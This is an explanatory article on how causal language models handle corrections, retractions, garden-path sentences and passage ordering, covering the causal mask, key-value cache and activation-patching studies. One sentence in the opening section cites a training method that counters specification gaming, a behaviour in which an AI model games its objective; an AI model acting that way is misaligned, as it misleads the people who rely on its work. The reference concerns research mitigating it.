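# Late Corrections and Instructions in Causal Language Models

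## What can a language model do when later text changes the meaning of earlier text?

Late recontextualization is the use of later text to change what earlier text means or whether it still counts. Examples include corrections, retractions, changed requests, orders to stop, and words near the end of a sentence that rule out the reading its beginning suggested. This is particularly difficult for causal language models, the kind behind most chat assistants and coding agents, because they predict text from left to right and later text doesn't change what they have already computed for earlier words.

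*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) describes an experiment that used sentence pairs like "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: the meeting is on Monday." A reader knows that the meeting is on Monday. A model can reach the same answer, but it can't change anything it computed for the first sentence. Late recontextualization fails if the earlier reading keeps its influence.

Two better-known weaknesses look similar to a failed correction. An instruction given at the start of a long conversation can lose influence as more text follows it. That instruction is still valid but has too little influence, whereas a failed correction leaves early text with too much. Models also tend to recall material from the middle of a long context poorly. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks of matching items that belong together, traces part of this to a lookup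 by position that works near the beginning and end of the context but is unreliable in between. This problem depends on where a fact appears and arises even when no later text contradicts it. The word "recontextualization" also names an unrelated training method, described in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, in which developers take answers to prompts that discourage misbehaviour and train a model on them as if the prompts had permitted it.

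### Hidden states and the causal mask

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the example has fourteen tokens. "Thursday" is token 5, "Correction" is token 7 and "Monday" is token 13. The model turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, about ten in a small model and a hundred or more in a very large one. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. At the bottom of the stack, the hidden state for "Thursday" reflects only that word and its place in the sequence. Higher up, it also reflects its context, for instance that a meeting takes place on that day.

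The surroundings come in through attention, the operation by which a position takes a weighted mixture of information from the positions it can see. From each hidden state the model derives three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. Position $t$ compares its query $q_t$ with the key $k_s$ of each visible position $s$, and the better the match, the larger the share of the value $v_s$ in the result:

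$$o_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\alpha_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad \alpha_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{r=1}^{t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Both sums stop at $t$ because of the causal mask, a table of numbers that the model adds to the matching scores before it takes the exponentials. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, write it as

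$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i\ge j\\ -\infty & \text{if } i<j\end{cases}$$

Row $i$ stands for the position that attends and column $j$ for the position it attends to. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, every later position gets a weight of zero. In row 5, the row for "Thursday", the first five entries are 0 and the other nine are minus infinity. "Monday" comes later, so it can attend to "Thursday" but not the other way around.

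The same holds however many layers the model has. At the bottom, the state of token $i$ depends on token $i$ alone. Now suppose that at some layer the states of tokens 1 to $i$ depend on nothing beyond token $i$. The next layer computes its state for token $i$ from those states and from nothing else, so that state cannot depend on anything later either. For the hidden state $h_i$ at any layer $\ell$, and tokens $x_1, x_2$ and so on, this gives

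$$h_i^{(\ell)}=F_\ell(x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

The state of "Thursday" is therefore the same list of numbers whether the next sentence confirms the date, corrects it or discusses the catering. Pustovit (2026) makes this argument in *Knowledge Packs* and tests it by computing the states for background passages in advance and loading them into the model with a question. The resulting answers matched those from ordinary runs on the passages and question together for all 700 questions, 500 with one model and 200 with another.

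The mask applies even when the whole text is there from the start. If a user pastes in both sentences at once, the model still processes "Thursday" as if the text ended there. Katz, Ringel and colleagues (2024), in *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs*, call the restriction unnecessary at this stage and point out that a human reader can go back to an earlier sentence. The blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers* that the mask is there for training. It lets a model process all positions of a training text in parallel and get exactly the results it would get one word at a time, which is how it will later have to write. Some models don't use the mask, and researchers have designed causal models that relax it. When attention runs in both directions, each new token changes the keys and values at every position, as *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) describes.

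### The key-value cache

The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the software that runs a causal model computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that each step then needs a query only for the current token, because the keys and values of all earlier tokens are already stored. When the model reaches the full stop after "Monday", it uses the thirteen stored entries, adds a fourteenth and predicts the next token.

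Providers also keep the cache from one request to the next. OpenAI saves the stored states for the start of a prompt and reuses them whenever a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. On some current models, it charges a twentieth of the ordinary price for the reused part. A developer who changes "Thursday" to "Monday" in the original message loses the cached states from that word onward, and the model has to process the rest of the conversation again, whereas adding a correction at the end leaves the cache intact. OpenAI advises developers to "append new messages rather than rewriting earlier turns", which saves money and time but leaves any error in the conversation. Ding calls an appended correction a weaker intervention than removing the text it corrects.

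### How later positions make up for it

The model cannot revise the states at earlier positions, but every position from "Correction" onward can draw on the first sentence and any text since. The state for "Monday" can encode that this day replaces another one. If the user then asks when the meeting is, the positions of the question can draw on both days and on the sign that one no longer holds. The mask therefore makes failure possible but not inevitable. Ding stresses that the architecture does not determine which states the answer will draw on, and found that a value that had been corrected still had some influence on later predictions in eight of nine models.

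Researchers partly know how a model updates what it has read. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied four open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on a puzzle about boxes. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy; then R and S swap contents, and the question is what Box R contains. A model might work out the whole new arrangement when it reaches the swap and look up the answer later, or it might keep the original arrangement and apply the swap only when it reaches the question.

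Oh and Demberg used activation patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with those from another to show which states cause a behaviour. For example, they might insert states from a prompt with a sock in Box S into a run where the box holds a cup. The models applied the box swap late. Information about the sock went directly to the answer from the sentence that introduced it. Information about which boxes had changed places travelled through positions after the swap, and it had more effect at the last position before the answer than at the end of the swap sentence. In one model, 38 of the 672 attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within the layers) were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

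In this puzzle, where the sock is still in one of the boxes after a swap, the model gets the right answer from the old states. But when a correction moves the meeting to another day, "Thursday" no longer applies, and a model that reads the old state without the update gets a wrong answer.

When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token adds a position where the model can compute with the correction already in context. Writing also helps with a limit on depth that nostalgebraist describes. Each layer can read only what the same layer stored for earlier positions, so the lower layers can't use a conclusion that the model reached only in the upper layers at an earlier position. Once the model has written "so the meeting is on Monday", the conclusion is part of the input text, and the lower layers can use it.

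Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, measured how much it helps a model to write a brief reason before revising its answer. They tested ten open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, all much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Each model answered a question, received a message withdrawing part of the evidence, and answered again. On bAbI, which tests whether a model can keep track of a changing situation, the models gave the right second answer in 56.4% of the cases where the answer should have changed. This rose to 80.1% when they wrote a brief reason first. Writing a reason brought no gain on a simpler task, where the models already got nearly all such cases right by answering directly.

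### Four points at which a late message can fail

Suppose a user tells an assistant that a meeting has moved from Thursday to Monday, and the assistant still treats it as being on Thursday. The message may have failed at delivery, acceptance, selection or revision, and the mistake looks the same from outside in each case.

A message has no effect on a model until it is in the context. This matters most for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools and read the results of each action before choosing the next. GitHub's *steering and queueing*, a documentation page for its Copilot development kit, describes two ways to send a message to an agent at work. By default, the message waits until the agent's current turn is over. A developer can instead choose "steering", which tries to insert the message during the turn but doesn't guarantee it. If the agent has already committed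 to a tool call, the message takes effect after that call. OpenClaw, another agent program, keeps an accepted message in a queue until the next break between steps, even when a tool runs for more than two minutes, so a correction won't stop a tool that is already sending invitations for Thursday.

A message can also arrive in time but lack the authority to change the model's response. OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by source in the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Models should follow a user's request unless it conflicts with instructions from the developer of the application or from the platform. If the developer has told the assistant to take dates only from the company calendar, the assistant may be right not to accept a user's statement that the meeting is on Monday. A model that doesn't accept a message is therefore sometimes behaving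 correctly, and someone who sees only the output may be unable to tell this from an oversight.

Delivery and acceptance would be issues for any kind of model. The causal mask affects selection and revision, because the states computed before the correction stay unchanged and later positions can still read them. (Removing the mask would not solve the problem, since the word "Thursday" would still be in the input.) Selection fails when the new value is available but the model uses the old one. *When Context Changes* (2026) distinguishes availability from selection because the hidden states can represent the current value well while outdated values get more of the attention. This can happen because the attention weights at any position add up to 1, so the two days compete for them. If a conversation mentions Thursday four times and Monday once, and all five mentions match the query equally well,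 Thursday gets four fifths of the weight they share. For Monday to get more, the model has to use the word "Correction" to score it well above each of the other mentions. Real models have many attention heads and need not follow this simple sum, but a single late mention can start at a disadvantage.

Revision concerns what the model has already concluded. Suppose the assistant had advised the user to book a hotel for Wednesday night. The correction changes the day of the meeting but doesn't mention hotels, so a model can answer "Monday" when asked for the date and still leave the booking as it was. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on memory in multi-agent systems, gives a similar example from travel planning. A confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old destination, while a later discussion of trains does not invalidate the itinerary just because both are about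 travel. Truth maintenance systems, a type of program from the late 1970s, handled such cases by recording the justification for each belief and revising the belief when its justification changed. A language model has no such procedure built in. Park and colleagues note that the withdrawn evidence and the model's earlier answer both stay in the context, and that nothing guarantees that the model will assess the matter afresh.

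Models also make the opposite error of abandoning an answer that is still right, and in one task this was much more common. The models had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B has priority and also the highest score, 9 against 7 and 5. After the message "Withdraw 'B has priority'", B is still the right choice. When answering directly, the models got such cases right only 46.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% when the withdrawal called for a different candidate. They often dropped a conclusion when one of its supports was withdrawn, even though another remained. When they wrote a brief reason, their accuracy on the cases where the answer should stay the same rose to 74.5%. A test containing only cases where the answer should change would have missed this problem almost entirely.

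## Does a model recover when a later word shows that it misread a sentence?

A single word can force the same kind of revision as a correction. Most people who read "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" take the deer to be what the man hunted, until they reach "ran". The deer must be the subject of that verb, so what the man hunted is left unstated. A comma after "hunted" would have made this clear from the start. This is a garden-path sentence, one whose beginning suggests a reading that a later word rules out. Such sentences are useful for studying late recontextualization because researchers know which words suggest the wrong reading and which word rules it out, and can compare the sentence with a version that has the comma.

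People who read "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" often notice the problem at "ran" but still keep part of their first reading, that the man hunted the deer. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) showed such sentences word by word to 36 students and as whole sentences to another 36, then asked questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?" They counted "yes" as wrong because the sentence doesn't say so. Some readers might answer "yes" because men who hunt often hunt deer, so the control was "While the man hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods", where the pheasant is the object of "hunted". Students who read word by word wrongly answered "yes" 44.0% of the time after the garden-path sentences and 21.4% of the time after the controls. For students who read whole sentences at their own pace, the rates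 were 28.6% and 10.7%. Students were nearly as confident in these wrong answers as in correct ones.

A longer description, "the deer that was brown and graceful", raised the share of wrong answers to 51.2% and 43.7%. This fits the idea that a reading is harder to give up the longer a reader has held it, although the longer description also made the control sentences somewhat harder. Plausibility mattered too, since wrong answers were about as rare as in the control when the short sentence had the deer pacing in the zoo. Christianson and colleagues concluded that readers often repair a sentence only until it seems good enough. Readers find a subject for "ran" but don't fully stop treating the deer as the object of "hunted". Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) attributed the lingering misreadings to competition between representations of the two readings.

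The abandoned reading can also affect how people complete an unrelated sentence. In the first experiment of *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences* (Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues, 2006), as Ding reports, participants read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object in 33.6% of completions after a garden-path sentence and 29.1% after the same sentence with a comma. The difference is small, but the fragments have nothing to do with deer or hunting, so the effect must come from the structure of the first sentence.

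### Surprisal

A language model doesn't slow down at "ran" as a reader does, so researchers look at how probable it considered the word. The surprisal of a word is

$$-\log P(\text{word}\mid\text{context})$$

With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/128 has 7. To detect a garden path, researchers measure how much the surprisal of "ran" increases when the comma after "hunted" is removed. For one such construction, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, cite an average difference of about 4 bits in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. This means the decisive word was about sixteen times less probable without the earlier clue.

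Models therefore show the effect, but people slow down much more than the models' surprisal predicts. One possible reason is that models keep more readings open than people do and so have less to revise. Timkey and colleagues tested this idea and found that none of their models produced surprisal that could account for the human effects. Ding cites a 2026 study by Yoshida and colleagues that closed the gap with suitably trained models, so the gap isn't inherent to language models.

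Surprisal can also miss an ambiguity that never causes trouble. In *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2*, Jurayj, Rudman and Eickhoff (2022) instead compared hidden states for sentences with and without the words that prevent a misreading. One of their examples begins "The captive walked into the dark cave lit by torches tried to escape". After "cave", the sentence could have continued "lit the torches", with the captive lighting them, but "by" rules this out. GPT-2's hidden states already differed between the two versions at "cave", just before the potential problem, while surprisal was not unusual at "lit".

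Neither method shows whether the model recovers. High surprisal at "ran" means that the model gave the word a low probability, but the model could still reach the right reading afterward. It could also reach the wrong reading when surprisal is low.

### Comprehension questions

The obvious test is to ask the model the same questions as people. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison with GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa in *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) report in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* that all four models made errors resembling human ones, and they then ran a larger study.

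Amouyal and colleagues used 69 sets of sentences and asked one of two questions about each sentence, either an easy one such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" or a harder one such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" Ten people saw each of the 456 combinations, and each person answered only one question so that nobody could learn to expect a trick. People got 95.4% of the easy questions right but only 37.0% of the hard ones. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, reached 78%, followed by the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 with 74%. Prompting models to reason step by step made no significant difference.

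These percentages overstate how often people or models misread the grammar. A man who hunts near a deer may well be hunting it, and Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", although they scored "no" as correct. They also tested sentences with the clauses reversed, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which removes the garden path but leaves the inference just as plausible. Among people, the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant for plausible sentences of this kind (p = 0.065). The difference was much clearer with verbs such as "wash". In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the boy washed himself, so the answer to "Did the boy wash the dog?" is definitely no. Models also showed a larger gap between the two orders for these verbs.

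Other tasks gave similar results. When Amouyal and colleagues asked models to split each sentence into two, nearly all models split the reordered versions correctly more than 90% of the time, and all of them did worse on garden-path sentences. The image generator DALL-E 3 drew a boy washing a dog for the garden-path sentence but not for the reordered one.

The causal mask can't be the only cause of such errors. Amouyal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Irwin and colleagues in which BERT also misinterpreted garden-path sentences, though its mistakes differed from those of people. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so its states for "the dog" can take "barked" into account. It's unclear how well the figures apply to the leading models of late 2026, since o1-preview came out in 2024. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025),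 a broader study by the same team, included only one family of closed models and none from Anthropic or Google.

### Features for both readings

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the two readings inside two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express a model's internal activations as combinations of features, with only a few active at a time. The texts that activate a feature often show what it represents. In Pythia, some features responded to subjects, others to objects, and others to the ends of subordinate clauses.

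Hanna and Mueller tested Pythia on fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill". This one could continue with a comma, if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was", if the bill is the subject of a new clause. Pythia preferred the comma. When Hanna and Mueller switched on the subject features at "bill", switched off the object features and moved the end of the clause to the verb, Pythia preferred "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

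On ambiguous fragments, features for both readings were active at once. Their average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41, and more than half the features for each reading were active, a high share given that any one feature is inactive on almost all text. The model had not fully committed to one reading, so the right one was partly available before the decisive word. Hanna and Mueller caution that they did not find all the relevant features. The 65 they examined for this construction don't reproduce the whole model's behaviour.

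They next tested whether a model uses these features again when it answers a question about the complete sentence. Pythia was no use for this because its score was 50%, exactly what chance would give. Gemma scored 70.9% on sentences like the one about the politician and 83.3% on an easier type, "The guitarist knew the song was too long". The features behind its answers barely overlapped with those that had handled the ambiguity (0.2% for the first type and 0% for the second), and manipulating the earlier features had little effect on its accuracy. Many of the features that mattered most simply promoted "Yes", and often responded to phrases like "Certainly".

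A correct answer from Gemma was not a sign that it had repaired its earlier analysis, and the model didn't appear to build a new grammatical analysis either. The finding comes from one 2-billion-parameter model, and larger models may well answer such questions differently.

### The effect on the next sentence

Ding used the approach of van Gompel and colleagues to test whether models keep using an interpretation after they have abandoned it. Each model read a garden-path sentence, called the prime, followed by an unrelated target sentence such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried". Ding tested whether the prime made the model more likely to treat "the baby" as the object of "washed". The study covered 24 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 124 million to 70 billion parameters.

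For each target, Ding compared the probabilities of two strings that contain the same words and differ only in the position of the comma:

$$L=\log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,})-\log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

In the first string the nurse washed the baby, and in the second the baby starts a new clause. The higher $L$ is, the more the model favours the object reading. The model calculates both probabilities after reading one of these primes:

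| Label | Prime | Role in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GP | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Garden-path sentence |
| CUE | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | Same verb, comma prevents the misreading |
| NB | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | No comma, but the verb can't take an object |
| NC | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | Comma and a verb that can't take an object |
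| TB | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. | The deer really is the object |

Comparing GP with CUE alone would mix up the abandoned reading with the missing comma, since a model might simply infer that this writer leaves out commas. GP and NB have the same punctuation but different verbs. Ding therefore used all four:

$$A_L=(L_{\mathrm{GP}}-L_{\mathrm{NB}})-(L_{\mathrm{CUE}}-L_{\mathrm{NC}})$$

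The first bracket gives the effect of using "hunted" rather than "slept" without a comma, and the second gives the same effect with a comma. Their difference, which Ding calls the residue, is the part of the effect that requires both a verb that can take an object and a missing comma. These are the only conditions under which the model first builds the object reading and then has to give it up. For comparison, the same calculation with TB in place of GP gives the effect of a real object.

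The main set contained 93 garden-path sentences with their controls, and no prime shared a content word with its targets. Ding ran 22 of the models on it. The residue was positive in all of them and clearly above zero in 21. It averaged 0.72 nats (units of natural-log probability), enough to double the odds of the object reading. An abandoned object reading thus had 76% as much influence on the next sentence as a real object, which gave the model no reason to abandon that reading.

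The residue was also positive in all 22 models on a second set of 48 sentences that Ding held out until the analysis was fixed, though the median was smaller, at 0.36 nats. On the sentences of Christianson and colleagues, the median across all 24 models was 1.05 nats. The residue also appeared when 12 models completed fragments such as "While the nurse washed", where it raised the share of completions with an object by 5.0 percentage points on average.

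Two further controls tested simpler explanations of the result. The first, "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", also lacks a comma, but "they" can't be an object. If the model had only become more likely to leave out commas, this prime would have worked as well as the garden path. The garden path's effect was 0.47 nats larger, about two thirds of the original residue. The second control, "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", contains the words "hunted the deer", but the deer can't be the object there. Its effect was typically only 12% of the residue, but it reached 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two Qwen models. In those models, a good part of the residue may therefore come from the words being next to each other rather than from a misreading.

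Garden-path sentences also had an opposing effect, because the model adapted to the structure that the first sentence turned out to have. Ding measured the surprisal of "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried", which should rise if the model still leans towards the object reading. Because of the adaptation, it changed by only 0.05 nats on average and fell in some models. In 21 of 22 models, the more surprising "ran" had been compared with the comma version, the less the leaning towards the object reading showed up at "cried". A stronger expectation of an object after "hunted" went with more of this leaning on both measures, in all 22 models.

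Ding tested this more directly by keeping the beginning of each prime and changing only its continuation, so that the object reading was equally strong but the decisive word was more or less surprising. More surprising continuations reduced the residue at "cried" in the three models where the earlier analysis had predicted it, and made no difference in the two where it had not. Psychologists have proposed both mechanisms for people, that a structure may stay active after use and that an error may shift expectations. The two have opposite effects in a garden-path sentence.

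The adaptation also explains why a direct copy of the human experiment gives misleading results. Seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models produced objects significantly less often after the garden-path version than after the comma version, and for Llama-3.1-70B the difference was 17.6 percentage points. The models had started to write garden-path sentences of their own. In up to 29% of completions, they continued with a new clause and no comma, which counts as a completion without an object. People in the original study spoke their completions aloud, so those had no punctuation. When the models' garden-path sentences are excluded, all 12 models produced objects more often after the garden-path version, by a median of 10 percentage points.

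### Replacing the states of "the deer"

The residue could come from the hidden states of "the deer". Up to and including those words, the garden-path sentence is identical to "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", in which the deer is the object of "hunted". Because of the causal mask, the hidden states of "the deer" are the same in both sentences. The states of "ran into the woods" come later and can reflect the correct reading. When the model gets to the nurse and the baby, it can draw on either set of states.

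Ding used activation patching, the swapping of hidden states between runs, to find out which it uses. The experiment went as follows:

1. Run the model on the garden-path sentence and keep its hidden states.
2. Run it on the comma version, where "the deer" is a subject from the start, and copy the states of those two words.
3. Run the garden-path sentence again, overwrite the states of "the deer" with the copies at every layer, and recompute everything after them.
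4. Give the model the target sentence with a cache that combines the two garden-path runs. In one test, only the keys and values of "the deer" come from the altered run. In another, only those of "ran into the woods" do.
5. Make the same replacements in the sentences with "slept" and calculate the residue again, which removes any effect of importing information about the comma.

Replacing the states of "the deer" left 37% of the residue on average across nine models, but only about 1% in the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. In Qwen3-8B-Base, 71% remained, so other positions must carry much of the residue in that model. Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" left all of the residue on average (101%) and nearly doubled it in the two largest models. This fits with the opposing adaptation, which Ding traced to the same later states.

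Overwriting hidden states might also do damage unrelated to grammar. Ding tested this by replacing the states of "the deer" with states from the same garden-path sentence preceded by "It was a quiet morning." These states differ in detail but still represent the deer as an object, and 70% to 111% of the residue remained. The fall in the main experiment therefore came from removing the object reading. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, replacing states only in the upper half of the layers had no effect, so the old reading passes to later text in the lower and middle layers.

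A simple classifier could tell from a noun's states whether it was a subject or an object, with 96% to 99% accuracy. Shifting the states along the classifier's direction removed more of the residue than shifting them in random directions, but only in three of seven models. The information seems to be spread more widely through the states than the classifier needs.

The old reading still influenced the later text, even though the correct one was available in the more recent states. This is a fairly pure failure of selection, but a mild one, since giving "the nurse washed the baby" a somewhat higher probability is not an error. Ding compared the residue with the tendency to answer "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" and found no positive relation across sentences. In the ten models that could answer the control questions, the correlations lay between -0.30 and 0.15. Both measures were reliable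 enough that noise is an unlikely explanation. A large residue is therefore not evidence that a model has misunderstood the sentence, and the old reading may persist even when the model answers correctly.

The study was also limited to English sentences and open models, and Ding defined the contrast $A$ after looking at the results of two models, so the later tests matter more than the first. Ding tried to strengthen the object reading with an introductory sentence ("The man had been tracking the deer since dawn."), but this raised the model's expectation of an object in only 48% to 64% of cases, when the check required more than 70%. The causal evidence for the residue therefore rests on experiments that alter the hidden states. In a different kind of garden path, where a sentence that begins "The student forgot the solution" goes on to say where the solution was, the residue was positive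 in 19 of 22 models but averaged only 0.03 nats. In Ding's experiment on corrected statements, most models picked up the corrected value by a different route, so the result for "the deer" may not apply to corrections.

### Ambiguous words and the order of layers

A model can also misread a word when the context it needs comes first, unlike with "the deer", where the decisive word comes later. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, give the example of John, who is going fishing and walks over to the bank. Asked whether he can make an ATM transaction there, a model may say yes. In one conversation, Google's Gemini recognised that the user meant a river bank, then treated the same bank as a financial institution in its next reply.

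Their explanation borrows the term "race condition" from computing, where it describes two processes that run in parallel but give the right result only if one finishes before the other. Here, one process works out the meaning of "bank" from the mention of fishing, and the other passes information from "bank" to the question. Both happen layer by layer, and at any layer the question can receive only the information that the states of "bank" contain by that point. Suppose that these states don't represent the riverbank meaning until layer 25, but their information passes to the question in layer 15. The model then works out the right meaning too late to affect the answer.

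For this to happen, there has to be a point after which the model stops adding new information to its representation of the question. Lepori and colleagues looked for it in Gemma-2-9B with three sets of questions, about words with two meanings, capital cities that the prompt had renamed, and the gender of people in various professions. In a typical prompt, someone with a fishing rod sees a bank, and the model has to say whether the bank is a geographical feature. In a second question, it has to say whether the bank is a financial institution. It must get both right, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance. Accuracy fell sharply on all three sets when the researchers made the task harder by adding up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.

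They then examined prompts on which the model succeeded about half the time. Attention from the question to the ambiguous word peaked in the middle layers. Around layer 20, roughly halfway up, the last token's state began to predict the model's answer. To test whether this was the cut-off, they blocked attention to selected sentences in five layers at a time. Blocking the sentence about the fishing rod made the model worse, and blocking the Wikipedia sentences made it better, but only in the first half of the layers.

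The explanation also holds that the model fails when it resolves the meaning of "bank" too late to use it. To see how the model interpreted the word at each layer, the researchers copied the word's hidden state into a separate prompt that got the model to describe it. When the original prompt contained unrelated sentences, the right meaning emerged at a later layer. It was also less clear overall for questions that the model went on to get wrong. These results support the explanation, but the correlation between unclear meanings and wrong answers could also arise if some examples were harder in every respect.

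Blocking attention to irrelevant sentences in the early layers is also a possible remedy, since it raised accuracy without retraining. This was easy here because the researchers had inserted the irrelevant sentences themselves, but in ordinary use something would have to identify them first. Lepori and colleagues got similar results with a smaller Gemma model and another model of about the same size. However, they designed the prompts as a stress test, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users will run into the problem.

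In all these prompts about words with two meanings, the clue comes before the ambiguous word, so the states of "bank" can encode the right meaning at some layer. If the user mentions the fishing rod only after "I see a bank", the clue can't affect the states of "bank" at any layer, and the model has to combine the two sentences at later positions.

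## Why does the order of question, options and evidence change the answer?

Researchers can measure how much a late clue can lower a model's accuracy by putting the same passage before or after the same multiple-choice question. Suppose a passage says that Ana usually takes the train to work but took the bus on Friday because of a strike. The question asks how she got to work on Friday, with the options train, bus, car and bicycle. If the passage comes first, the model's states at "bus" in the list of options can encode that Ana took the bus on Friday. If the passage comes last, those states are the same whatever it says about Ana.

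Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, compared the two orders in 21 causal models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used four tests with four options per question. LogiQA has logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam, SciQ has science questions with a short supporting passage, and RACE-M and RACE-H come from English exams at Chinese middle and high schools. Each prompt ended with "Among A to D, the answer is:", and they took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

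Accuracy averaged 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with the passage last, a gap of 14.72 points. All 21 models did worse with the passage last, by 10.0 to 18.6 points. The last column of the table gives the results with the options repeated after the passage.

| Test | Passage first | Passage last | Passage last, options repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 39.1% | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| SciQ | 94.2% | 86.9% | 91.8% |
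| RACE-M | 74.3% | 49.6% | 63.5% |
| RACE-H | 69.5% | 48.8% | 59.7% |

The gap is largest on the two RACE tests, which have much longer passages, and Ok and Lee conclude that the order matters more when the passage is long. But the tests also differ in other ways. On LogiQA the models did poorly even with the passage first, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Many SciQ questions need no passage, and a version of Google's Gemini answered 92.7% of the test's questions correctly without one. Passage length also doesn't explain why the gap is larger on RACE-M than on RACE-H, which has longer passages.

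### Three explanations

Two tests by Ok and Lee suggest that lack of practice with the unusual order is not the main reason for the gap in accuracy. They reasoned that prompts with the passage first are more common in the data used to train models to follow instructions. If practice were the reason, models with this training should show a larger gap than the base models they came from, but the two gaps were about the same, at 14.12 and 14.70 points. Ok and Lee also added up to five solved examples in the unusual order to the prompt. Even five raised accuracy by only 3.1 points on average, which left it far below the result for the usual order.

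Another possibility is that the models had lost track of the options by the end of the passage, as can happen with material in the middle of a long context. When Ok and Lee asked for each option word for word, the models got 94.7% right with the passage last and 93.5% with the passage first. They therefore still had the options but did not choose well among them. (Newer models are also better at finding material in the middle. According to *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025), Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 find a single fact almost perfectly even in the longest contexts they accept.)

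Ok and Lee favour the third explanation, that the causal mask prevents the option tokens from attending to the passage. If so, models that process text in both directions should not show the gap. Flan-T5, whose encoder processes the whole prompt in both directions before its decoder writes the answer, had a gap of 2.30 points. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which have only an encoder, had a gap of 0.02 points.

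The figure of 0.02 is very weak evidence for the mask, because these models scored between about 21% and 24%, when guessing would give 25%. A model that can't do the task in either order won't score much worse when the order changes. Flan-T5 is a better comparison, since its four versions scored 53% to 77% with the passage first. Dream is better still. It is a 7-billion-parameter model that writes by gradually filling in missing words and can attend in both directions within a block of text. Its base version scored 77.6% with the passage first, 78.0% with the passage last and 61.6% without it, so it made good use of the passage in either place.

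FalconMamba, also with 7 billion parameters, processes text from left to right but has no attention. Instead, it carries a compressed record of the earlier text from one word to the next. Its base version lost 18.2 points when the passage came last. This suggests that the problem comes from processing text in one direction, with or without a causal mask.

### Changing what the options can read

Ok and Lee also tested the 21 causal models on prompts with the passage first while blocking only the attention from the options to the passage. Accuracy fell from 69.26% to 42.46%.

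That is well below the 54.54% that the same models reached with the passage last, so the intervention must have done more than hide the passage from the options. One 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 97.8% to 24.5% on SciQ, although it scored 93.3% with the passage last. Averaged over the individual results, the Qwen models lost about 40 points and the Llama and Gemma models about 12. The smaller loss is more informative, because cutting this one connection hurt the Llama and Gemma models about as much as moving the whole passage to the end, which lowered their scores by about 14 points.

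In the opposite experiment, Ok and Lee used activation patching to copy the options' states in the middle and later layers from a run with the passage first into a run with the passage last. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points on average, with effects ranging from a gain of 16.6 points in Qwen3-4B to a loss of 5.6 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 21 models, 15 improved, but the six Llama models got slightly worse on average. The patching experiment therefore doesn't support the explanation for Llama, although the blocking experiment does.

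A user can get a similar benefit without access to the model's internals by repeating the options after the passage. Unlike the first copy of "bus", the second can attend to the news about the strike. This raised accuracy for every model, by 8.2 points on average, and recovered a little over half of the gap. Repeating the whole prompt relies on the same principle.

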